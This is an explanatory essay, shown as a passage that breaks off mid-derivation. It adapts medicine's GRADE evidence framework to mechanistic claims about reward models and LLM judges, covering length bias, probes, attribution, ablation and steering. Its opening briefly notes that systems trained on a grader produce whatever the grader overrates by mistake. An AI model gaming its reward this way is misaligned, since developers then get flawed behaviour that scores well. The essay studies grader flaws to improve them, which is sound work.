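# Grading the strength of evidence behind mechanistic claims about reward models

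## Reward models and the claims made about their insides

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers train it on human preferences, then use its scores to train other AI systems, mainly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Developers can also prompt an ordinary LLM to score or compare answers, in which case it is called an LLM judge. Reward models and LLM judges are both graders, and a system that learns from a grader tends to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including responses the grader scores highly by mistake.

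Researchers have recently begun to study the insides of reward models as well as their scores, and to publish mechanistic claims, which are statements that some internal part of a model represents, causes or computes something. A typical claim is that a reward model's tendency to overrate long answers lies along one direction in its activations, the numbers it computes while turning text into a score. This claim can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others.

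### Training on preferences

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

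Each preference example contains a prompt, the response a person preferred, and the response they rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, cautions against treating these labels as ground truth. Annotators judge under instructions and time pressure, reasonable annotators may disagree, and some may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, cut off the final part that predicts the next word, and attach a linear layer that outputs one number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. Training then relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

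P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at about 82 percent. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice: about 0.20 if the person chose A, about 1.70 if the person chose B. A choice of B therefore triggers a much larger adjustment, which pushes r(B) up and r(A) down.

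The percentage depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82 percent, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and calls the result a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

### How the scores reach other models

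Reinforcement learning is one way to train a language model using a reward model's scores. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used another in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they scored five responses with a reward model and labelled the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They then trained two language models directly on these pairs. A simpler use, which needs no further training, is to generate many candidate answers and keep the one with the top score.

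An LLM judge writes its score as text instead of computing it in a scoring layer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a template combines a question with a candidate answer, and the judge replies with a score from 1 to 10. Developers use judges to rate answers in benchmarks and to provide reward in training, so a judge's errors can spread just as a reward model's can. The difference in design matters to anyone studying the internals, because a reward model is built to output one number, while a judge chooses among tens of thousands of possible words, only a few of which are scores.

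The best-known error of graders is length bias, the tendency to score longer responses higher regardless of how helpful they are. Shinoda and colleagues illustrate it with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, heavily formatted and false, attributing the colours to an invented "autumn hormone". The other is short and correct. FsfairX, an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap is a 50.4 percent preference for the false answer. The example therefore shows the direction of the error more than its size, though a developer who kept only the higher-scoring answer would still keep the false one.

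### The residual stream and the reward direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector of activations, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. The stream at any depth equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the components have added up to that point, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks.

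A reward model computes its score from the stream at the last token, after the last layer. Call that vector h. The score is

r = w·h + b,

where w is a fixed vector of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The vector w is the reward direction. In the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined, h and w have 4,096 entries each.

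Three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (0.5, 1, 0.2), b = 0.1 and h = (2, −1, 3). Then r = 1 − 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose further that h is the sum of an initial encoding (1, 0, 1), an attention output (0, −1, 1) and an MLP output (1, 0, 1). Multiplying each of these by w gives 0.7, −0.8 and 0.7, and adding b brings the total back to 0.7. The score splits exactly into one share per component. (Real models also rescale the stream before the final step; the split takes that rescaling as given.)

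By the same formula, shifting h along any direction at right angles to w leaves r unchanged, however much information that direction carries. The formula fits some reward models less well. ArmoRM, the other model in Nadaf's study, scores 19 separate objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so it has no single reward direction.

### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction, that a researcher fits to activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. To probe for length, a researcher collects activations for long and short answers and looks for a rule that separates them. The simplest method subtracts one group's average activation from the other's and uses the difference as a direction.

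Attribution, as in the worked example above, splits a score into the arithmetic contributions of the model's components without changing the model.

In ablation, the researcher intervenes on the model by removing a component's activation, or replacing it with a neutral value such as zero or its average over many inputs, and records how the score changes. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with one from the model's run on a different input. Preference pairs suit this well because a researcher can copy one component's activation from the run on the rejected answer into the run on the preferred answer and measure how far the score falls.

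Steering means adding a chosen direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activations while the model runs. If adding a supposed length direction raises scores and subtracting it lowers them, the direction causally influences the score.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers turned to SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In a reward model, multiplying a feature's direction by w estimates how many points one unit of that feature adds to the score.

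### How the tools reached reward models

Researchers developed most of these methods on other kinds of network and applied them to reward models late. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and by mid-2024 SAEs worked on language models with billions of parameters. In 2023 Marks, Abdullah and colleagues posted an early attempt on the forum LessWrong. They looked for traces of the reward in language models that had learned from it, and did not study a stand-alone reward model. They trained SAEs on small models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, and compared versions tuned with a reward against the originals. In one experiment they rewarded the smallest model for continuing film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote descriptions of the features. Of the 50 features they sampled, 21 had descriptions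 about opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the untuned model. The team conceded that these counts could not show that the model had internalised the reward.

*SAFER* (2025) applied SAEs to reward models to find safety-related features. In 2026, researchers extended this work to open models of the size that developers use in practice. Nadaf released a software library for two 8-billion-parameter reward models and others like them. The standard tools had needed rebuilding because they end in a projection onto the model's vocabulary, which reward models lack. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including the leader of RewardBench2, a public ranking. Xu and colleagues analysed the activations of three open judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters. This kind of study requires a model's weights, so the reward models inside the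 large laboratories' training pipelines remain closed to it.

### Four strengths of claim

On its weakest reading, *presence*, the claim that length bias lies along one direction in a reward model means only that the activations contain information about length. A probe that separates long answers from short ones is enough to support this. The bar is low because a model that has processed a whole answer almost certainly carries some trace of its length. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe could read a length direction at right angles to w in the final activations, even though that direction would add nothing to the score.

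A *contribution* claim is that some component adds to the score along the reward direction, and adds more as the answer gets longer. For example, one late MLP might add 0.8 points to a long answer and 0.1 to a short one. Attribution settles this by arithmetic, but it doesn't show how the score would change without that component, because others may carry the same signal and make up the loss. Conversely, an early layer may add almost nothing directly to the final sum yet supply the input for everything after it. Nadaf's library keeps the two quantities separate, and in the two models Nadaf tested, a component's contribution did not predict the effect of removing it.

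To claim an *effect* is to say that changing the component or direction changes the score. Fein and colleagues tested this for length. They took correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, had a language model write wordier versions that were still correct, and computed the difference between the average final activations of the two groups. Then they removed that direction, p, from the activations of new answers:

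h′ = h − (p·h)p.

In an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. The benchmark's material was quite unlike the mathematics problems used to find the direction.

When the scoring layer is linear, removing p lowers the score by (p·h)(w·p), which is the answer's position along the length direction times the overlap of that direction with w. At this last stage, the length direction's contribution to the score is the same as the effect of removing it. The experiment therefore shows that length information reaches the scoring layer and affects the score, but not how that information arose. Fein and colleagues state that they use "mechanistic" narrowly, to mean interventions with measurable effects, and offer no circuit-level explanation.

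An effect can also be real but very small. Shinoda and colleagues found the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with length and four other features of style, and replaced those activations with their median values. On benchmark pairs in which the shorter answer was better, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.93 to 78.02 percent. Subtracting a fixed penalty for every character, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, raised accuracy to 85.12 percent but reduced it on pairs in which the longer answer was better. Those neurons therefore seem to account for little of FsfairX's length bias.

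For length bias, the strongest claim is that a researcher has found the *mechanism*, the route by which the model normally turns length into points. To support it, the researcher would have to show where in the network the length signal arises and which components carry it to the scoring layer on ordinary, unedited answers. Blocking that route should remove the bias without changing other behaviour (necessity), and the route on its own should reproduce the bias (sufficiency). Full success is rare. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit, meaning a set of connected components proposed to explain a behaviour, typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in that behaviour.

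Steering alone does not show how a reward model normally produces its scores, since an added direction may change the score through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Xu and colleagues steered judges along directions for seven biases, including verbosity. Steering forward reproduced biased scores on clean answers, steering backward restored normal scores on biased ones, and random directions of equal size had roughly a tenth of the effect. They conclude that steering along each direction is sufficient to control the bias, but they decline to call the direction the judge's natural pathway because that claim would need separate tests.

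### What people do with the findings

Confidence in these claims matters because people act on them. Fein and colleagues propose using their projection to repair reward models already in use. Shinoda and colleagues trained language models on labels from their edited graders. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on labels from the edited FsfairX, won 51.2 percent of comparisons with a reference model, up from 49.7 percent when trained on labels from the unedited version. The average length of its answers barely changed, from 2,368 to 2,345, so shorter answers probably don't explain the gain.

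Findings about a reward model's internals can also determine whether developers use it at all. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models, and they advise developers to consider this when choosing a reward model for a given system. Nadaf proposes alarms that would go off during a reward model's training when its weaknesses change.

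Several newer reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues penalise long answers so heavily that they score short wrong answers above long correct ones. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) classes this as overcorrection, and warns more generally that a fix for one bias can shift training pressure onto another.

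How strong a claim needs to be depends on the decision it supports. Flagging likely errors requires only evidence that the relevant information is present in the model. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor on their bias directions to flag answers that a judge was about to underrate. On three benchmarks absent from its training, it scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.63 for a predictor that used the text. The predictor would be just as useful if the directions had no causal effect. Editing a grader requires evidence that the edit has an effect and that it leaves sound judgments alone. A developer who approves a grader for a new kind of task because its length direction has been removed is assuming that length cannot affect the score in any other way, which is a claim about mechanism.

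## How medicine grades evidence, and what carries over

People who write clinical guidelines also have to decide how much evidence a decision needs. Since 2000 a collaboration of methodologists and clinicians has developed a procedure for this called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, use or endorse it. Raters assign one of four levels of certainty (high, moderate, low or very low) to a body of evidence, which is usually every study that a systematic review has found on one question.

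Gordon Guyatt acknowledges in *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025) that two decades of separate papers left the guidance out of date and poorly organised. He and a large group of co-authors therefore restated the essentials that year in Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the medical journal *BMJ*.

### The question and the starting level

A rater first specifies the patient population, the intervention, the comparison (the alternative to that intervention) and the outcome. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, uses the standard abbreviation PICO for these. The rater then rates the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials may measure deaths reliably but quality of life poorly.

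The rater also has to choose which claim to rate. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let raters ask either whether a treatment has any effect or whether its effect exceeds the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients perceive as important. The final certainty level is the rater's confidence that the true effect lies on one side of the chosen threshold.

Study design sets the starting level. Evidence from randomised controlled trials starts at high, because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Evidence from observational studies, in which nobody assigns the treatment at random, starts at low because of confounding. People who take a drug may be richer, fitter or sicker than people who don't, and statistical adjustment may not remove every such difference.

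### Five reasons to rate down

The rater lowers the evidence from its starting level by one step, or occasionally two, for each serious problem. Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran a study, such as letting doctors know which patients received the drug. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has raters sort the studies into low and high risk, and rate down if the high-risk ones dominate. It suggests a cut-off of 55 or 65 percent of the statistical weight. If the low-risk studies carry enough weight, raters compare the two sets of results. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, while six smaller, high-risk trials found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not rate down. If the two sets had agreed, they could have pooled all nine trials, since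 a flawed study may still reach the right answer.

Inconsistency is unexplained variation between studies. Reviewers can sometimes explain it by showing that a treatment works differently in different groups of patients. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) say reviewers should write down these possible explanations before anyone sees the results, ideally list no more than three, and state the direction of each expected difference. The results may not support even a sensible prediction. For example, reviewers who studied early HIV treatment in patients with tuberculosis expected it to do worse in people with very low counts of CD4 immune cells. The results leaned the other way, but the difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.12).

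A rater who has only one study does not rate down for inconsistency. An unrepeated finding therefore avoids a penalty it might have received if someone had tried to repeat it.

Indirectness is a gap between what the studies examined and what the rater wants to know. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) write in *Core GRADE 5* that differences between patients seldom matter much, because a treatment's relative effect rarely varies between old and young or between sicker and healthier people. They worry most about surrogates, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. For example, the first evidence on new treatments for advanced kidney disease showed effects on calcium and phosphate, but patients want to avoid fractures and heart attacks. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating of evidence on calcium and phosphate by two levels, but perhaps by only one for bone density,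 which may predict fractures better.

Imprecision comes from having too little data. Raters look at the 95 percent confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, and rate down if it crosses the threshold they have set. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. A rater has no reason to rate down if the threshold is saving any lives at all, or saving at least 5 per 1,000, but must rate down if it is 10 per 1,000. If an interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, raters usually rate down two levels.

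Guyatt and colleagues also distrust very large effects in small samples, even when the confidence interval does not cross the threshold, because attempts to replicate such early results often fail. For continuous outcomes, their rule of thumb is at least 800 patients.

Publication bias arises when researchers, journals or sponsors hold back disappointing results. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. Investigators could make this count only because the agency had a record of every trial. Without such a record, raters have to guess. If there are ten or more studies, they can plot each result against its precision and look for a gap where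 small negative studies should be, but such a gap can have other causes. Raters usually record publication bias as "undetected".

### Reasons to rate up

Observational evidence starts at low, but raters can raise it for reasons such as a large effect if they have found no serious flaw in it. They may raise it one level if the relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. Modelling studies suggest that confounding seldom produces effects that large. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs (interval 2.98 to 6.68), which raises that evidence from low to moderate.

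Raters may also raise the grade if the effect grows with the dose. Guyatt and colleagues warn that confounding can produce the same pattern. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee developed pancreatic cancer more often, but heavier smokers also drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause.

*Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*, which applies GRADE to animal experiments, lists a third reason to rate evidence up, opposing confounding, which is confounding that should have hidden the effect. If doctors gave a new drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better, the true benefit is probably larger than it looks. Core GRADE doesn't list this reason, but it has raters consider the direction of any bias before they rate down. Doctors in unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine knew who was taking it and would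 have tended to blame symptoms on it. The trials still found no clear increase in side effects, so the reviewers had no reason to rate down for the lack of blinding.

### One rating from start to finish

Reviewers of treatments for mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, lowered their evidence rating from the top level to the bottom. They compared widening the valve in an operation with widening it through the skin, to see which better prevents symptoms of heart failure over the long term. They found six randomised trials with 458 patients, so the evidence started at high.

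The trials measured the area of the valve opening at 30 months, a surrogate for long-term symptoms, which none of them measured. The reviewers therefore lowered the rating of the evidence to moderate for indirectness. The average difference in area was 0.13 square centimetres, with an interval from 0.09 in favour of one method to 0.35 in favour of the other, so they lowered the rating to low for imprecision. They lowered it again, to very low, because the trials' results were inconsistent.

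The reviewers' best estimate was still that the two methods differ little in their effect on symptoms. The certainty rating determines how firmly anyone may state that estimate. In GRADE's standard wording, a treatment improves an outcome at high certainty, "likely" improves it at moderate certainty, and "may" improve it at low certainty. At very low certainty, reviewers say only that they are very uncertain about the effect.

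### How far raters agree

Raters make judgments at nearly every step, and they sometimes disagree. Guyatt and colleagues report that studies of RoB 2, a widely used tool for assessing bias in randomised trials, found low agreement between raters. Teams have often misapplied the first version of ROBINS-I, the corresponding tool for observational studies. Review teams also set different thresholds for calling a trial high-risk. One required a single failed checklist item, another required two out of seven, and a third required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable. A study with two failures would therefore count as sound in one review and flawed in another, which can be enough to move the final rating by a level.

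Whether highly rated findings hold up better than poorly rated ones depends partly on how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and on that Guyatt and colleagues write that "we do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know". Core GRADE attaches no probabilities to its four levels, so "moderate" does not mean, say, a 70 percent chance of being right. The most useful part of a rating is the explanation that comes with it, because a critic who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong.

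### The dispute over mechanisms

Under GRADE, knowing how a treatment works adds little certainty that it works. GRADE treats evidence about the intermediate steps mostly as surrogate or indirect evidence, and Guyatt and colleagues call reasoning from mechanisms "less secure" than evidence from the patients in question.

Because hormone therapy lowers the concentration of lipids in the blood, researchers predicted that it would reduce deaths from heart disease, but it did not. Auker-Howlett and Wilde (2019), in *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, discuss the philosopher Miriam Solomon's general argument from such cases. Solomon argues that mechanisms interact, unknown ones can cancel the known ones, and an incomplete account can seem complete. She concludes that knowledge of mechanisms helps researchers choose which treatments to test but provides no evidence that a treatment works. Jeremy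 Howick, who has also written on the philosophy of medicine, accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence when researchers know the mechanism well enough to predict how it will respond to a new treatment, but concedes that they often do not know it that well.

Auker-Howlett and Wilde reply that Solomon's argument defeats mechanistic reasoning only when that reasoning is used alone. A correlation between a treatment and recovery may have some other cause, and an unknown mechanism may cancel the effect of a known one, but each kind of evidence makes up for the weakness of the other. Their example is hepatitis C, for which doctors switched from ordinary interferon to a version with an attached polymer that keeps it in the body longer. Even at three doses a week, ordinary interferon left patients with too little of the drug for two days out of seven, and the virus replicates fast. Auker-Howlett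 and Wilde argue that this knowledge, combined with evidence of a correlation, was part of the case for the new version.

The EBM+ programme (EBM stands for evidence-based medicine) has turned this argument into proposals for practice. In *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*, Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018) define a mechanistic study as one that provides evidence of the details of how a cause leads to its effect, whether through a laboratory experiment, a scan, an autopsy, an animal study or a simulation. They point out that trials are often too small to detect harms, and recommend that drug approval committees receive a systematic analysis of the mechanistic evidence alongside that of the trials.

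Face masks are a test case for whether reviews should include mechanistic evidence. In 2023, a review in the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews, considered only randomised trials and found the evidence on masks inconclusive. A narrative review in 2024 added mechanistic evidence and judged the case for masks strong and consistent. Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol*, attribute the disagreement to differences in how people value evidence. They plan a new review that will combine trials with mechanistic evidence and use Bayesian methods to calculate how confident one should be that masks work.

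*Mechanisms Matter* (Ratnayake, 2026) examines the five trials that the Cochrane review used to compare surgical masks with N95 respirators, which fit more tightly and filter better. In two of them, the investigators assumed that infection spread mainly through large droplets, so they had staff wear masks only near patients with symptoms (within 1 metre in one trial and 1.83 metres in the other). One of the two also required masks during risky procedures. Neither trial found a significant difference between surgical masks and respirators. If infections also spread through fine particles that fill a room, staff in both groups breathed them in unprotected for much of their time, and the trials had little chance of detecting an advantage for respirators. In a trial in Beijing, two groups wore their masks for the whole shift, and respiratory illness diagnosed from symptoms affected 17.1 percent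 of those in surgical masks and 7.2 percent of those in respirators.

That gap did not appear in laboratory-confirmed influenza, which affected 0.2 percent of the surgical-mask group and 0.5 percent of the respirator group. Ratnayake also proposed the explanation after the results were known, so it would count for little under Core GRADE's rules for inconsistency. But part of the argument doesn't depend on the results. A trial of masks worn only near patients is indirect evidence about masks worn all day, and a rater could already mark it down for that under GRADE.

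GRADE panels already use mechanistic evidence to lower their confidence in a treatment. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then changed the protein that the antibodies bind to, and the drugs neutralised the virus much less well in laboratory tests. The panel made strong recommendations against the drugs without any new trials. GRADE and EBM+ therefore agree on this use of mechanistic evidence, but they disagree about whether it can also raise confidence. The record of failed predictions favours GRADE's caution where the mechanism is the only evidence, and EBM+ is more convincing where a correlation already exists and the open question is whether it is causal.

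Whether mechanistic evidence is indirect also depends on the question. *An abductive inferential system approach to weight of evidence syntheses* (Parrott, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examines whether smoke from burning waste and other airborne hazards gave American soldiers lung disease. Few direct measurements of exposure exist, and nobody can now make more. Parrott and colleagues therefore split the question into smaller ones, grouped into categories based on the work of Austin Bradford Hill, an English epidemiologist and statistician. In 1965 Hill listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal, including its strength, its consistency, its timing, whether it grows with the dose and whether a plausible mechanism exists. Parrott and colleagues treat a study of lung tissue as indirect evidence on whether deployment causes disease, but as direct evidence on whether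 the lungs of deployed and non-deployed soldiers differ.

Parrott and colleagues concluded that deployment raises the risk of some lung diseases, whereas a 2020 report by the US National Academies had found the evidence inadequate. They attributed the disagreement mainly to the method of combining evidence, though newer studies also played some part. Adapting a grading method to a new field is likely to affect the grades.

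### From patients to reward models

Each element of GRADE has a rough counterpart for claims about the insides of a reward model or an LLM judge.

| GRADE element | In medicine | For a mechanistic claim about a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Question and outcome | Patients, treatment, comparison, outcome | Model, component or direction, comparison, change in score; also whether the claim is one of presence, contribution, effect or mechanism |
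| Threshold | Smallest difference that patients find important | Smallest change that matters to a decision, such as which of two answers wins |
| Starting level | High for randomised trials, low for observational studies | Depends on the claim: a probe can support presence, while effect and mechanism require interventions |
| Risk of bias | No blinding, missing data | A probe that detects something correlated with its target; an edit that produces activations the model never normally has |
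| Inconsistency | Unexplained differences between trials | Unexplained differences between prompt sets, methods or models |
| Indirectness | Different patients, surrogate outcomes | Different models or kinds of text; attribution used in place of ablation |
| Imprecision | Few patients, wide intervals | Few prompts, few models |
| Publication bias | Unpublished negative trials | Directions, layers and features that researchers tried and left out |
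| Large effect | Relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 | An effect many times that of random directions of equal size |
| Dose-response | More of the drug, more of the effect | A score that moves steadily with steering strength |
| Opposing confounding | An effect that appears although confounding should have hidden it | A direction found on one kind of text that still works on a very different kind |
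| Final level | High, moderate, low, very low | The same four levels |

GRADE's numerical cut-offs carry over less well than its headings. The cut-offs of 2 and 5 come from models of confounding in studies of people, so they don't apply to a steering experiment in which the researcher chose the steering strength. Reward scores also have no natural unit, so a threshold in points would mean something different for each model. A rater could instead count how often an edit changes which answer the model scores higher.

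Medicine uses mechanisms to predict what will happen to patients, whereas in interpretability the mechanism is often the claim itself. By Parrott and colleagues' reasoning, removing a direction and measuring the score gives direct evidence that the direction affects the score. Solomon's objection applies again when someone uses a finding about a model's internals to predict its behaviour. Shinoda and colleagues' edit to FsfairX is a parallel to hormone therapy, because it neutralised neurons that tracked length but barely improved the model's accuracy. Attribution is similarly a surrogate for the effect of removing a component, and it was a poor one in the two models Nadaf tested.

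Experiments on models are also much easier to control. A researcher can score the same answer with and without an edit, whereas no doctor can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Clinical trials randomise patients to get around that problem, which an ablation does not have. It can still be unclear what the edit changed. If a direction that separates long answers from short ones also carries information about formatting, attributing a steady rise in score with steering strength to length may repeat the mistake about coffee.

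These experiments are quick and cheap compared with clinical trials, so a researcher may be able to try a hundred directions and report only the best one. No regulator keeps a record of the other ninety-nine, so nobody can count the unreported results the way researchers counted the missing antidepressant trials. Rerunning the same code on the same model can catch mistakes, but it doesn't test whether the result depends on the choice of prompts, layer or method. GRADE's leniency towards single studies is also harder to justify here, because researchers can usually download a second open model, whereas a second clinical trial can take years.

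Finally, models take the place of patients in these studies, and there are very few of them. Fein and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Nadaf each studied between two and five. Running 10,000 prompts through one model is like taking 10,000 measurements of one patient, because the confidence interval narrows only for that model. Doctors can often apply a result to patients unlike those in the trial because relative effects tend to carry over. Assuming the same of reward models is risky. Fein and colleagues, for example, found that length bias ran in opposite directions in different models. A rater should therefore be more willing than a medical rater to lower the grade when the tested model differs from the model in use.

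## What each kind of experiment can show

In GRADE, the starting level of evidence depends on whether investigators assigned the treatment at random or only observed who received it. Similarly, some experiments on reward models use probes or attributions to record what happens inside a model as it runs, while others use patching, ablation or steering to change something and record the result. The starting level for a mechanistic claim depends on whether the experiment measured the quantity that the claim is about.

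### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, usually drawn as rungs of a ladder. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on the internals of language models, and they fit reward models equally well.

An association question is about whether two things go together, such as whether the activations at layer 20 differ between long and short answers. An intervention question is about what happens when someone changes one of them. For example, does the average score fall when a researcher removes the length direction? A counterfactual question is about a single case that has already happened, such as whether an answer that scored 3.1 would have scored less without the length direction.

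Evidence at one level doesn't settle a question at a higher one. For example, if activations at layer 20 correlate with the score, they may be affecting it, or a property of the answer, such as its number of bullet points, may be affecting both.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. The question "Does layer 20 matter for length bias?" has several possible estimands. One is the accuracy of the best linear probe for length at layer 20. Another is the average change in score, over a stated set of answers, when a researcher replaces that layer's output with its average value. The probe could be 99 percent accurate even if the change in score is zero.

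An estimand is identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Often several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and a researcher can then claim only what they all have in common. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of explanations an equivalence class.

These sets can be very large. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and on average about 536 ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them under intervention.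 They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once lowered the number, so there may be fewer readings in models that use the same neurons for many tasks. Nobody can run this count on a model with 8 billion parameters, but a circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may still be one of many that do.

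Joshi and colleagues argue that patching normally answers only intervention questions, because a counterfactual also requires a model of what else shaped that particular run and what to hold fixed. This seems a smaller obstacle for reward models, because scoring an answer involves no chance and the text determines every activation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat language models the same way, with the prompt as the only outside input. Rerunning the same answer with one activation changed therefore shows exactly what the score would have been after that change. It is harder to show whether the answer would have scored lower if the model had represented it as shorter, because a researcher has to know that the edit changed only the model's information about length.

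### What four experiments support

A probe can support only the claim that information is present in the model, and attribution can support only the claim that part of the model contributes to the score. Neither method measures how the score changes when we change something inside the model.

Patching shows how much the score changes, on the tested answers, when one component's activation is replaced with its activation from a different run. Nadaf's library patches in both directions. Copying an activation from the rejected answer into the preferred one tests whether the component is necessary for the high score, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to produce one. Neither test shows that the component is the only route to the score. Lin and Liu (2026) list three assumptions behind that stronger claim: the patched components account for every causal pathway, the patch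 does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and the measured output captures the behaviour of interest.

Steering shows that adding a direction changes the score at the tested strengths. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts from contrasting answers and added each one to Skywork's residual stream. For every concept, the score rose linearly with strength, by 1.00 point per unit for agreement, 0.91 for verbosity and 0.71 for hedging. Nadaf interpreted the linear rise for agreement as a strong signal that the model represents the concept as a direction.

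A simpler explanation is that adding αv to the final activations changes the score by α(w·v), apart from the effect of rescaling, which gives a straight line whatever v means. Dividing each concept's slope by the cosine between its direction and w (a measure of how closely the two align) gives a figure between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts, which fits this explanation. Steering towards either confidence or hedging raised the score, even though the two are near-opposites. Steering towards verbosity also raised it, although Skywork gave lower scores to the longer answers when Nadaf compared three pairs with the same content. The run shows that the six directions overlap with the reward direction, but not that Skywork rewards the six concepts.

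On GRADE's scale, evidence from a probe can start at high for a presence claim, and evidence from attribution can start at high for a contribution claim, because each method measures exactly what the claim is about. For stronger claims, some experiments start at a lower level than others.

| Experiment | What it measures | Start for an effect claim | Start for a mechanism claim |
|---|---|---|---|
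| Probe | How well activations predict a property of the text | Very low | Very low |
| Attribution | Points that a component added in one run | Low | Very low |
| Patching or ablation | Change in score when a component's activation changes | High | Low |
| Steering | Change in score when a researcher adds a direction | High, for the added direction | Low |

Interventions start with a rating of low as evidence for a mechanism because they usually don't rule out other mechanisms that could produce the same result. A rater has reason to give a higher rating when a study tests both necessity and sufficiency and rules out specific alternatives.

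### Splitting a score into layer contributions

Attribution starts with a rating of "low" as evidence for effect claims, partly because of what Nadaf found when comparing it with patching. The comparison begins with the split that attribution relies on.

Skywork has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer adds an attention output a and an MLP output m to the residual stream. If e is the initial encoding of the last token, the stream at the end is

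h = e + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a₃₁ + m₃₁).

Taking the dot product of each term with w and adding b gives

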